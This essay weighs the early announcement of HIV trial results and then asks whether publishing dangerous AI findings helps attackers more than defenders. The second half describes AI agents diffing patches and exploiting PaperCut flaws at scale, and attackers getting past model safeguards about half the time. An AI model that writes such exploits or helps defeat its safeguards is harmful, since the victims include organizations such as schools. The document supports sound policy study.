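On 29 October 1985, three doctors from Laennec Hospital in Paris told a crowded press conference that the drug cyclosporine had produced a "spectacular biological response" in people with AIDS. The choice was surprising because doctors use cyclosporine to suppress the immune system so that the body won't reject a transplanted organ. The French team reasoned that HIV multiplies inside active CD4 cells, the white blood cells it destroys, so keeping those cells inactive would stop the virus from multiplying and allow the cells to recover.

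The French doctors had results from two patients, one of them treated for less than a week, according to Time's *Furor over an AIDS Announcement*. The Press' *More haste might not mean less A.I.D.S* (1985) adds that tests on four others were under way, which explains why some reports gave the number as six. Fauci told reporters that no scientist he knew would go to the press after treating six patients for a week, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported. The doctors conceded that firm conclusions would be premature but said it was "ethically necessary" to share what they had seen, much the same argument that ACT UP later made with better evidence.

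One of the first patients died on 9 November, after about three weeks of treatment. The Los Angeles Times' *Had 'Favorable' Response to Controversial Drug : Patient in French AIDS Test Dies* (1985) reports that, according to the doctors, the patient had arrived with serious lung and brain infections and had responded well "biologically". The death therefore does not prove that the drug did harm, but it does show that a rise in CD4 cells was a poor predictor of whether a patient would live.

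The announcement reached patients. Synapse's *This Date in UCSF History* (1985), reprinted from a San Francisco campus newspaper, reports that people asking about the drug swamped the city's main AIDS clinic. In the same article, a worker at a local support organization said he had seen no particular surge of interest and that most patients "don't run after cure-alls". Neither account describes patients taking cyclosporine because of the news.

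Later research on cyclosporine gave no reason to think that delaying disclosure would have harmed patients. *Cyclosporin A*, a review of the drug's history, describes a pilot study in which nine AIDS patients had severe toxic symptoms and improved after they stopped taking it. Some evidence did favor the drug. In a small, non-randomized study of 53 transplant patients with HIV, 31% of those on cyclosporine developed AIDS within five years, compared with 90% of the others. But when researchers added cyclosporine to modern HIV drugs in a trial of 54 people, they found no apparent benefit.

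### AZT for people without symptoms

Critics of early publicity can easily fault the cyclosporine announcement, because almost any standard of evidence would have ruled it out. It is harder for them to fault the publicity around ACTG 019, the randomized AZT trial that its monitoring board stopped in August 1989. Louis Sullivan, the US health secretary, called the result "a turning point" in making AIDS a treatable disease.

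The full results appeared the following April in *Zidovudine in asymptomatic human immunodeficiency virus infection* (1990). Zidovudine is another name for AZT. After an average of 55 weeks, 33 of 428 people on placebo had developed AIDS (7.7%), compared with 11 of 453 on the lower dose of AZT (2.4%). Over that time, the lower dose prevented about one case of AIDS for every 19 people who took it. The researchers warned that they did not know whether the drug would help people live longer.

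By then the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already extended its approval of AZT, in March 1990, to anyone with HIV whose CD4 count was below 500, and NIH had issued matching guidelines. Epstein gives an estimate that 600,000 Americans met that description but did not have AIDS, compared with about 50,000 who were living with the disease. Ellen Cooper, an FDA official, had doubts about giving the drug to so many fairly healthy people to protect the small share who would get AIDS in any one year.

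European researchers were more cautious. Anthony Pinching, a British immunologist, listed fifteen questions about AZT in symptom-free patients that the trial had left open. He thought the eight months without a published paper had made the disagreement worse, and argued that US officials had gone beyond the data because they wanted to see progress. A British, Irish and French trial called Concorde was already testing whether to start AZT at once or wait for symptoms, and its investigators decided to continue.

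The first results came out in April 1993, and *Concorde* (1994), by the Concorde Coordinating Committee, reported the full results a year later. Of 1,749 people without symptoms, half had started AZT immediately and half had taken a placebo until they seemed to need treatment. After three years, 92% of the first group and 94% of the second were alive. In both groups, 18% had developed AIDS or died. A later analysis that pooled nine trials also found no lasting benefit from starting immediately. Immediate treatment halved the rate of progression in the first year, but after six years there was no difference between the groups.

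So ACTG 019's result was correct for the first year, and *Concorde* also found an early delay in illness, which then disappeared. The mistake was to treat a one-year benefit as a reason to start a drug that patients would take for the rest of their lives.

That mistake harmed patients mostly through side effects. In Concorde, 99 people in the immediate group stopped their capsules because of problems such as nausea, headaches and anemia, compared with 38 in the deferred group. More people also died in the immediate group, 96 against 76, but chance could explain the difference, and some of those deaths were from accidents, overdoses and unrelated cancers. Concorde's dose was twice what had become standard by the time the trial ended, so American patients may have had fewer side effects. No one knows how many people took AZT early because of the 1989 announcement.

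Waiting for peer review would not have prevented any of this. The *New England Journal* published the trial with an editorial titled "Early Treatment for HIV: The Time Has Come". Reviewers could check what had happened over 55 weeks, but only a longer trial could show what would happen in the third year. The announcement made that longer trial, Concorde, harder to run. In October 1989 its investigators began letting doctors give AZT to participants with low CD4 counts, even if they had no symptoms. American researchers later argued that so many people had switched from placebo to AZT that the two groups had become too similar to compare. The investigators replied that participants in the immediate group had been on AZT for 81% of the time before they fell ill, compared with 16% in the deferred group.

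Concorde also showed why the French doctors' cell counts were poor evidence. People who started AZT at once had about 30 more CD4 cells per microliter than the others for at least three years, but did no better. The investigators noted that if they had judged the drug by cell counts, they might have stopped the trial early "with a false-positive result".

### The Thai vaccine trial, 2009

The first sign that a vaccine might prevent HIV infection came 25 years after Heckler's forecast. On 24 September 2009 the American and Thai sponsors of RV144, a trial of more than 16,000 people in Thailand, announced that a combination of two vaccines had cut infections by 31%. The result was barely statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 1% to 51%.

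The researchers had analyzed the data in three ways and announced one of them.

| Analysis | People included | Infections, vaccine | Infections, placebo | Reduction | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified intention-to-treat (announced in September) | 16,395 | 51 | 74 | 31.2% | 0.04 |
| Intention-to-treat | 16,402 | 56 | 76 | 26.4% | 0.08 |
| Per-protocol | 12,542 | 36 | 50 | 26.2% | 0.16 |

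An intention-to-treat analysis counts everyone the researchers assigned to a group. The modified version left out seven people who already had HIV when they received their first shot, five of them in the vaccine group. The per-protocol analysis kept only people who had followed the vaccination schedule. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the vaccine did nothing, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Only the announced analysis met that standard, and it did so because it excluded seven of the 16,402 participants.

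News of the per-protocol result leaked within about two weeks. The Wall Street Journal noted, in coverage collected by KFF, that investigators commonly release that analysis along with the main one. All three analyses came out on 20 October, when the *New England Journal* published the trial. The sponsors explained in the U.S. Military HIV Research Program's *Detailed Results from RV 144 HIV Vaccine Trial Published Today* (2009) that the detailed data had been under embargo until then, and that the analysis they had announced was the most clinically relevant.

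The sponsors had a reasonable case for that analysis. A vaccine cannot prevent an infection someone already has, and earlier HIV vaccine trials had left such people out, as Jefferys pointed out in *First Signal of Vaccine-Mediated Protection Against HIV Infection*, written for the activist organization Treatment Action Group. He added that the per-protocol analysis ignored infections in the first six months, although much of the vaccine's apparent effect had come early. But *HIV vaccine trial under fire*, by Butler, reported that Adel Mahmoud, a former head of Merck's vaccine business, thought the per-protocol analysis was the most valid one for a vaccine. Tim Peto of Oxford thought the result was likely to be chance.

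But the embargo is a poor excuse. It did not stop the sponsors from releasing the favorable figure, so it is hard to see why it would have stopped them from adding one sentence about the other two. They also told the public about the vaccine 26 days before anyone could examine the data, though nobody stood to gain from the speed. The program's director said the vaccine would probably have no immediate public health benefit, and its effect was below the investigators' 50% minimum for approval. By the formula for the cost of delay, waiting those 26 days would have caused no deaths.

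The early announcement misled mainly readers of the news, along with researchers who had to wait a month to judge the claim. In 2016 the HVTN 702 trial began testing an adapted version of the vaccines in South Africa. Its sponsors stopped the vaccinations in early 2020, after 129 infections among vaccinated people and 123 among those on placebo. The strain of HIV and the level of risk differed from those in Thailand, so this doesn't prove that the Thai result was a fluke, but it makes a large or lasting effect much harder to believe.

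### Warnings that came early

Early announcements can also mislead by raising an alarm. In January 2007 the monitoring board for a trial of cellulose sulfate, a vaginal gel intended to protect women from HIV, found more infections among women using the gel than among those using a placebo. There were 35 infections among 1,333 women in all. Ramjee, Govinden and colleagues (2007) recall in *South Africa's Experience of the Closure of the Cellulose Sulphate Microbicide Trial* that the sponsor told investigators on 29 January and the press on 31 January.

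Some of the coverage was dreadful. One South African newspaper reported fears that "hundreds" of women had caught HIV as "human guinea pigs". Some people believed the gel contained the virus, and partners of women in unrelated trials pressured them to drop out. A second trial of the gel, in Nigeria, did not find the same danger. Still, the sponsor was right to move fast. Within a week the South African researchers had collected the gel, which had never been shown to work, from 80% of their participants.

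The 2018 warning about dolutegravir is the hardest case, because heeding it meant giving up an HIV drug that suppresses the virus faster than efavirenz, the older standard, and has fewer side effects. Many African countries were preparing to switch to dolutegravir, and Botswana already had. A research program there called Tsepamo was recording birth defects in government hospitals. It had begun partly to check whether efavirenz caused neural tube defects, which are severe malformations of the brain and spine.

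In the spring of 2018 the researchers looked at dolutegravir as well. Among 426 babies whose mothers had been taking it when they conceived, four had neural tube defects, nearly eight times the rate with other HIV drugs. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the American and European drug regulators issued warnings on 18 May, two months before Zash, Makhema and Shapiro published the figures in *Neural-Tube Defects with Dolutegravir Treatment from the Time of Conception* (2018). The program continued to record births and neural tube defects after the warnings.

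| Tsepamo results | Defects with dolutegravir at conception | Rate | Rate with other HIV drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | 4 of 426 | 0.94% | 0.12% |
| July 2019 | 5 of 1,683 | 0.30% | 0.10% |
| July 2020 | 7 of 3,591 | 0.19% | 0.11% |
| July 2022 | 10 of 9,460 | 0.11% | 0.11% |

The researchers had good reason to report the first signal. If dolutegravir had carried the same risk as the other drugs, they would have expected about half a case in 426 births, and the chance of seeing four or more was roughly 1 in 500. But people who monitor drug safety make many comparisons, and some will produce a 1-in-500 result by luck. The original cluster was probably chance, since only six more cases followed in about 9,000 births, a rate of 0.07%.

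In the meantime, WHO advised women who could become pregnant to take dolutegravir only with reliable contraception, and some countries kept all of them on efavirenz. *Risks and Benefits of Dolutegravir- and Efavirenz-Based Strategies for South African Women With HIV of Child-Bearing Potential* (Dugdale and colleagues, 2019) modeled these options for about 3.1 million women over five years. Giving every woman dolutegravir instead of efavirenz would prevent 13,700 deaths among women but add 4,400 among children. WHO's approach would lead to about 4,800 more deaths in total than giving every woman dolutegravir.

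That estimate assumed a 0.67% risk of neural tube defects, the best figure available in mid-2018. Using the rate the program had found by 2022 removes most of the 4,400 children's deaths from the estimate and makes the restrictions look much worse. But the model covered five years, and WHO recommended dolutegravir for everyone after 14 months, in July 2019. South Africa did not begin its national switch until late that year, so some women there would have waited for the drug even without the restrictions. The restrictions probably caused deaths, but far fewer than a five-year figure suggests, and the actual number is unknown.

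The researchers still had good reason to disclose the possible risk. If it had been real, it would have meant about eight extra cases of a devastating defect in every 1,000 births, and women planning a pregnancy would want to know that. The greater mistake was to turn an uncertain warning into a restriction. In July 2018 a group of African women with HIV met in Kigali and objected to blanket exclusion from the drug. They wanted the information and the right to decide for themselves, which is what ACT UP had asked for in 1989.

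### Good news came out sooner

These announcements are individual cases, chosen because something went wrong. John Ioannidis looked at HIV trials more systematically. *Slow Publication of Negative Trials* (1998) summarizes his study of 109 randomized trials from 1986 to 1996, with 43,708 patients. Trials with positive results were published a median of 2.2 years sooner than those with negative results. He also examined each trial's size and design, the age of its patients and who managed the data, but only the statistical significance of the result predicted how long publication took.

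This weakens the claim that HIV research had become open and fast. Someone reading the journals in 1992, for example, would have seen most of the recent successes but few of the recent failures, and would have thought the drugs worked better than they did. Ioannidis warned that early meta-analyses could exaggerate the benefits of treatment for the same reason. This imbalance can arise without dishonesty, because researchers have less reason to hurry to publish disappointing results and editors have less reason to want them.

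News spread quickly when a monitoring board found that a product was hurting people, as with cellulose sulfate. Delays were most likely when results showed that a drug made no difference. Patients needed these results too, as the activists had found when they smuggled in ribavirin. Clinical alerts do little to get such results to patients sooner, because nobody issues an urgent notice about a drug that had no effect.

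### The defenders' reply

Supporters of early disclosure had two main answers. One was that further research corrected most of the errors. Concorde corrected the advice on AZT, the full RV144 paper supplied the missing analyses, and later data from Tsepamo corrected its own warning about dolutegravir. This is true, but while the RV144 correction took 26 days, the advice on dolutegravir took 14 months to change, and the AZT correction took more than three and a half years. The AZT correction also depended on European researchers who did not accept that the Americans had settled the question. If they had stopped Concorde in 1989, as Americans on the ACTG 019 committee felt obliged to do with their own trial, the mistake would have lasted longer.

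The other answer was that patients preferred uncertain knowledge to none. Project Inform, the San Francisco treatment group, openly held this view. It praised NIAID for releasing the ACTG 019 findings without waiting for journal publication, and wrote that patients who had pushed to get AZT quickly should not be surprised that doctors understood it poorly. At a 1989 conference, its founder, Martin Delaney, accepted some responsibility for the flaws in the first AZT trial, because activists had "screamed and hollered" for speed.

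Project Inform may not have spoken for patients in general. Many activists in New York distrusted AZT from the start. Michelle Roland, a San Francisco activist, later told Epstein that she had represented activists, who were only a subset of people with AIDS. Concorde offers some evidence of what patients themselves thought. Of its 1,749 participants, 611 joined after October 1989, when American officials had already announced that early AZT worked. They accepted an even chance of getting a placebo, though their doctors could switch them to AZT if their CD4 counts stayed low. They evidently did not think the American announcement had answered the question.

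Fauci gave Epstein a more practical defense. Once a monitoring board had stopped ACTG 019, he said, everyone would have known, and making them guess why would have been unacceptable. That is a good argument for saying something promptly, but it does not justify the treatment guidelines that followed or announcing only one of the three analyses.

### When early disclosure was reliable

The early announcements that held up came from randomized comparisons whose data an independent monitoring board had seen, and other people could soon check or correct the results. The cyclosporine announcement had neither a randomized comparison nor a board. The dolutegravir warning came from a survey of births, in which the mothers on different drugs might have differed in other ways, but it was easy to correct because the hospitals kept recording every birth.

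ACTG 019 and RV144 show that randomization and a monitoring board can protect a trial's findings without protecting the claims that officials and sponsors build on them. In the trial of AZT in pregnancy, the outcome that mattered was whether the baby had HIV, which doctors could establish within months. An early announcement was safe because the trial had answered that question. ACTG 019 measured who had developed AIDS after about a year, but patients wanted to know whether they would live longer. Announcing its result early was safe only if the announcement was limited to saying that AZT delayed AIDS for a year and that nobody yet knew what happened after that.

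The chance to correct a mistake is the condition that an early announcement can most easily destroy. Once people believe a treatment works, participants leave the placebo group, doctors stop enrolling patients, and the trial that might have found the mistake loses its comparison group. The Concorde trial kept its comparison group because enough participants stayed off AZT for long enough. A sponsor who announces a result early therefore needs to keep following the original patients and support at least one other trial that could prove the announcement wrong.

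## Does publishing dangerous AI results help attackers more than defenders?

Early announcements in HIV research did harm when a claim was false or went beyond its evidence, but an AI result can do harm because it is true. If researchers announce a way to make a model break into a common type of server, and the method works, attackers can use it on real servers. Checking the result before announcing it does not remove this danger, and the details that reviewers ask for may add to it.

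Attackers and defenders both read published research, and a company that learns how an attack works can often stop it. Publication therefore makes people less safe only if it helps attackers more than defenders, a comparison known as the offense-defense balance. There is a fair amount of data on this balance for software flaws, a little for openly released AI models, and very little for biology.

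### What each side gains

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) borrows the idea of an offense-defense balance from international relations, where scholars had applied it to weapons such as the machine gun. The paper lists the factors that determine whether publishing a scientific finding helps attackers more than defenders. The list is theoretical, supported by examples but no data set. It also leaves out benefits unrelated to security, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so a finding could help attackers more than defenders and still be worth publishing.

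Attackers gain nothing from a publication if they would have had the knowledge anyway, for example because some of them could discover it independently and share it with others. To use a paper, attackers must notice it, understand it and supply whatever it leaves out, which could be a few lines of code or an entire laboratory. Knowledge meant for defense can help them too, since a forger can learn what to avoid from a published description of a detector.

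The attackers who gain most from a published finding are skilled enough to use it but not to discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". An intelligence agency with its own AI researchers may learn little from a paper, and a swindler who cannot understand it learns nothing. Who benefits also depends on what the researchers release. A new idea helps capable groups that were close to finding it themselves. Code helps less capable groups, because capable ones could write their own from the paper. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Releasing them lets anyone run the model, which helps people who cannot afford to train one.

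Defenders may already have the knowledge too. A warning is most useful when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knows which ones matter. It adds little if there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology. When a warning tells defenders something new, its value depends on how many people start looking for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. A company can fix its own website in one place, but a fix that millions of people must each install spreads more slowly.

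Shevlane and Dafoe compared several fields, and their examples differ most in the defenses available.

| Knowledge | Is there a defense? | How does it spread? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in software | Usually a patch, often within weeks | Automatic updates, or at once on a website |
| How to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key (published in 2003) | Nothing simple and fully effective, short of giving up master keys | By hand, building by building |
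| How to make a dangerous virus | For some viruses, no vaccine | Nothing to spread if no vaccine exists |
| Uranium enrichment, in the 1960s | Almost none, since a centrifuge design does not help anyone build a shelter | Very little to spread |
| How to imitate a voice with AI | Detectors, which forgers can learn to evade | People must stop trusting voices they recognize |

Researchers often justify publishing by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing, or that their paper adds only a little to what is already in print. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave both points out of the decision and have researchers ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". Otherwise every group could publish because it expected the others to, and their decisions to publish would make those expectations come true.

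### GPT-2 and the comparison with software flaws

Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to a dispute about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The model could write plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, reviews and comments, so the company held back the weights of the larger versions and released them in stages. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw tell the software's maker before they tell the public.

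OpenAI's critics also borrowed arguments from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own copy of GPT-2 to show that an attacker could easily do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticized the delay because he thought such models were not dangerous. When his own team released one, he said it did carry dangers, which was a reason to release it so that researchers could study how to guard against them. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, partly to help people detect it. The team made the largest version available to everyone after several months.

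OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019 and reported no strong evidence that anyone had misused it. This is only mildly reassuring, because fake text that fools people is hard to notice. The staged release probably did little to prevent misuse, since the students' copy was available before OpenAI finished. OpenAI worried too early about GPT-2, but it was broadly right about the misuse that came later with better models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, finds that people use AI-generated content for scams, fraud and blackmail. In experiments on influence, such content can be as effective as human-written text. The report also notes that systematic data on how common and how severe these harms are remains limited.

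Disclosure often works well in software, which made the comparison with AI attractive. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. New flaws are also fairly easy to find, so an attacker may find one without help. If all this were true of AI, publishing after a short warning would be sensible.

Shevlane and Dafoe think publishing dangerous AI results often does not help defenders more than attackers, because much AI misuse exploits the way people deal with one another. They describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which is useful, very old, and impossible to remove with an update. Warning the public that any text might be fake is also an imperfect defense, because people may come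 to distrust true reports.

Automatic detection is a popular defense against fakes, and a model that generates fake text can help detect it. But forgers can train their systems to evade a detector. When the Grover team filtered the model's articles through its detector, the articles that got through were harder to catch, unless the team then trained the detector on many of them. Even a good detector is not always practical. A detector for fake voices might have to monitor everyone's calls, and would sometimes flag real people.

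The chance that others will make the same discovery independently may not favor publication either. The defenders are often large technology companies that employ many AI researchers, so they are the most likely to make the discovery themselves. They would then learn little from publication, while weaker attackers could learn a great deal. Some governments could build the technology without help, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging by the most capable attacker, since many others have less talent and computing power. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would on balance make misuse worse in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing software flaws would.

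This conclusion was reasonable in 2020, when AI misuse mostly meant fake text, voices and pictures. It now needs correcting because AI systems can find flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. Programmers can patch those flaws, so the evidence from computer security applies directly to findings about how to make a model do this. Whether that favors openness depends on whether patches still arrive in time.

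### Does disclosure speed up attacks?

The best study of this question predates AI that can write exploits. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws that finders made public immediately, known as full disclosure, with flaws they first reported privately. The study used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, according to their article for the LSE Business Review. The alerts came from 2006 and 2007, according to a Temple University course summary. The researchers matched them to the dates and characteristics of flaws in a national database, then modeled how soon attacks began and how they spread.

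Attacks on fully disclosed flaws started sooner, spread faster and reached more of the firms. The effect was stronger when many flaws were coming out at once, perhaps because security staff were too busy to handle them all. But the total number of attacks was about the same under both kinds of disclosure, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. The researchers think they ended sooner because defenders had put protections in place faster and attackers moved on.

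The study therefore supports the claim that disclosure helps attackers, but it also suggests that disclosure makes defenders work faster. Mitra and Ransbotham say it does not show that private reporting is better. The equal total of alerts also does not show that the harm was equal, because an alert records suspicious activity that may not lead to a break-in, and early attacks reach more unpatched computers. The comparison was also not randomized. People who found flaws chose how to disclose them, and the flaws published immediately may have differed from the rest in ways the models did not account for.

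More recent figures show how quickly attackers move after a flaw becomes public. The broadest are in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), from the security firm VulnCheck, which examined 495 flaws newly confirmed as targets of real attacks. *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports another firm Rapid7's figures on how long flaws take to reach the US government's list of flaws that attackers are using. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) draws on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business.

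| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time from publication to evidence of attack | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) | Garrity |
| Share attacked on or before the day of publication | 28.9% (2025) | 23.4% (first half of 2026) | Garrity |
| Flaws attacked within 31 days of publication | 194 (2025) | about 200 (first half of 2026) | Garrity |
| Median time from publication to the US government's list | 8.5 days | 5 days (2025) | Infosecurity Magazine |
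| Mean time from publication to the US government's list | 61 days | 28.5 days (2025) | Infosecurity Magazine |
| Mean time from patch to attack | Higher | −7 days (2025) | Kutscher |

The figures look inconsistent because they measure different things. The government's list is selective and included only 12 of the 61 flaws that VulnCheck saw attackers use against its own test machines. Kutscher's figure is negative because attackers often used a flaw before the software's maker had released a patch. It is also a mean, so a few flaws that attackers had exploited secretly for months could lower it a lot.

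All three sources report that the usual time to attack has fallen, but none shows that AI was the cause. Kutscher says Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches "were the direct result of AI". Garrity found that the number of flaws attacked within a month of publication stayed about level while the number of published flaws rose by 45% in six months. If AI had been turning most new flaws into attacks by the middle of 2026, the number attacked within a month should have risen sharply.

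The evidence from later in the year is more worrying. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January to August. According to Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*, the group counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that rate, the 2026 total would be about 210, roughly two-thirds more than in 2025. The researchers attributed the increase to attackers quickly exploiting published flaws, rather than to a surge in secret ones. They thought attackers might be using AI to compare old and new versions of a program, since the difference shows what the patch fixed and so where the flaw was. In November, Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*,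 reported that Google had found an AI system built to do this.

Monthly disclosures also more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. According to Mitra and Ransbotham's results, full disclosure helps attackers most under these conditions.

### The PaperCut attacks

An attack in August 2026 shows how little time defenders may now have to install a patch. On 27 August, PaperCut, which makes print-management software for schools and offices, published a warning about two flaws. Four days later a single attacker, probably a Russian speaker, set AI agents to work on them, according to GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks on the internet. The agents compared the patched and unpatched software, wrote exploits and broke into their first real victim in just under four hours. The next morning, hundreds of agents got into 11 organizations in 26 seconds. They eventually compromised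 at least 440 systems at 395 identified organizations in 48 countries.

The attacker was less successful afterward. GreyNoise saw the attacker gain full control of the wider network at only 12 organizations, although the attacker had not yet followed up on many of the others. A firewall completely stopped at least one attempt, so ordinary precautions could still protect an organization.

PaperCut followed computer security's recommended practice by having a patch available when it published the warning. But the attack hit copies that customers ran on their own servers, so Shevlane and Dafoe's point about fixes that many people must install applies. According to Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, the median time to patch a flaw that attackers are known to exploit is 87 days, which leaves an attacker who needs four days most of three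 months to use it.

Disclosure also harms some organizations more than others, and an announcement that helps a large technology company can expose a school. Of the 440 systems, 204 belonged to schools and other educational organizations. GreyNoise attributes this mainly to PaperCut's customer base, but many schools also have few people to install patches quickly. Ransbotham and Mitra had warned that poorer and less sophisticated groups may bear more of the burden of disclosure.

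PaperCut still had reason to announce the patch, since its customers could not have installed one they had never heard of. But the 2020 assumption that a patch fully resolves the problem is true only of computers that have the patch, so the balance in cases like this favors defenders only if customers install it within days.

### Would attackers have found it anyway?

Keeping a flaw secret doesn't protect anyone from an attacker who already knows about it. Garrity's figures show roughly how often this happens. For 23.4% of the exploited flaws, or about 116 of the 495, there was evidence of an attack on or before the day the flaw was published. Some attackers had evidently found those flaws themselves or learned of them privately, though many others could still have learned of them from publication. For the remaining 379 or so, the earliest evidence of an attack came after publication. That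 doesn't prove publication caused those attacks, because an attacker might have found the flaw later without help, and early attacks can go unnoticed.

AI should make independent rediscovery more common. IT Brief New Zealand published an argument that a secret flaw will stay useful for less time once many people can search large programs at machine speed. This is a prediction, but at least one case supports it. In May 2026 Google described the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working exploit for a flaw unknown to the software's maker (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Google was highly confident that AI had also helped to find the flaw. The criminals planned a mass attack, but their own mistakes probably interfered with it, and the maker released a patch.

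When others can rediscover a result more easily, the case for long secrecy is weaker because the secret will not last, but hints are also more dangerous. A programmer quoted by Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, found that AI agents could locate a flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about", before a public patch existed. Defenders used to get more protection from withholding the enabling detail, the part of a finding that lets a reader reproduce a dangerous capability. If an AI agent can work out the rest from a rumor, even saying that a flaw exists gives some of that detail away. One programmer's experience cannot show how often this works, and it probably works better for an ordinary bug than for a new scientific method.

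Defenders also use AI to find flaws. Of 1,061 flaws that Garrity could attribute to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws published in that period. He concludes that wider access to the best models is more likely to help defenders, and that people had exaggerated the danger. He cites Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic used its models to search for flaws and reported 23,019 findings. Only 126 of these had become published flaws, and attackers had exploited one of those.

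Those numbers support a weaker conclusion than his. If Anthropic had published all 23,019 findings at once, attackers might have exploited many more, so the low count could mean that withholding worked. Garrity's data also end in June, before the PaperCut attacks, and he notes that evidence of exploitation often surfaces long after publication. According to Google, one group of attackers was exploiting an AI-found flaw in BeyondTrust software within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were exploiting it by the end of the week. So far, flaws found with AI seem no more dangerous than others, but they give defenders many more to fix.

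### Misuse of openly released models

Open release means letting anyone copy and use a method, code or trained model. For models, the important step is releasing the weights. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers can watch how people use the model, close an abuser's account, or add a safeguard later. Once the weights are public, users can change the model or remove its safeguards, and the company cannot take it back. According to a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by IISD, a sustainable development institute, misuse of these open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace.

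Closed models can also be misused. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report*, published in November 2025, found that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts could get past safeguards about half the time. Open release removes protection that is already imperfect, so the danger it adds is smaller than the total danger of the model. That protection still has some value, since repeated attempts can attract attention and get an attacker's account closed.

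The update also found that open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Supporters of openness can reasonably argue that keeping a capability closed therefore delays its spread by only a few months. Critics can reply that defenders use those months to prepare, and that the lag is short only because some developers keep releasing their weights. Both points are correct, but a company deciding whether to release its own model has to take other companies' releases as given, while governments might be able to change them by agreeing on a common rule.

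There is clear evidence that people misuse AI in general. Bengio and colleagues report more signs that attackers, including groups associated with governments, use AI in real cyberattacks. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the same assessment, adds that underground markets sell ready-made AI tools that reduce the skill an attacker needs. But the evidence on cyberattacks comes partly from AI companies' own security analyses. A company can study how people use a model on its own computers much more easily than how they use downloaded weights, so counts of known cases could make open models look safer than they are.

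The PaperCut attacks are a well-documented exception. GreyNoise could follow the campaign because it was watching the attacker's machines. The attacker's agents ran on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Ezra and Zhang (2026) note in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* that it was a cheap open-weight model rather than a frontier model from an American laboratory. The case shows that an openly released model was good enough for a serious attack in 2026, a possibility people were still debating when OpenAI released GPT-2. The attacker might also have succeeded with a different model.

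For biology and chemistry, the evidence mostly concerns what models might make possible. Bengio and colleagues say that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help beginners develop biological weapons. Fattahi (2026), summarizing their assessment in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reports that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse. Neither finding describes an actual attack. Failing to rule out a risk is also weak evidence for it, and a tool with potential for misuse may be far more useful to people making vaccines than to attackers.

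The argument for restraint in biology therefore rests mainly on how bad an attack could be and how slowly a defense might arrive, and it is still a strong argument. People can learn from thousands of attacks on software and adjust their rules for disclosure, but nobody should want enough attacks with engineered diseases to learn the same way. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. When a harm is rare and severe, good data might not be available until after it has happened.

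### The case for openness

Supporters of openness can point to computer security, where secrecy has often protected careless companies more than users. Shevlane and Dafoe summarize the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that software flaws are hard to hide and that programmers fix them once they know about them. Ransbotham and Mitra make the related point that a company may not treat a flaw as urgent without public pressure. They also found that attacks ended sooner after full disclosure, which is some of the best data in favor of openness.

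Outside scrutiny matters for AI models because a developer has an interest in finding its own product safe. Researchers who have the weights can test a model in ways that a company's online service might not allow, and the company cannot withdraw their access if it dislikes the results. They can also build detectors and other defenses, as the Grover team did. These benefits are plausible, but nobody seems to have measured them in a way that allows comparison with the harm from misuse.

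Secrecy also leaves power with whoever holds the secret. If a company withholds a method for breaking into computers, the company and any government it informs can still use it, and the public has to trust them without knowing what they have. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) counts the wider distribution of decision-making power among the main benefits of open models, along with innovation, competition and transparency. Even Shevlane and Dafoe accept that openness gives outsiders some view of the projects inside AI laboratories, which they need to hold the laboratories to account. This argument is political, so a reader who fears a few powerful companies more than many weak criminals could accept all the figures on exploits and attack speed and still prefer open release.

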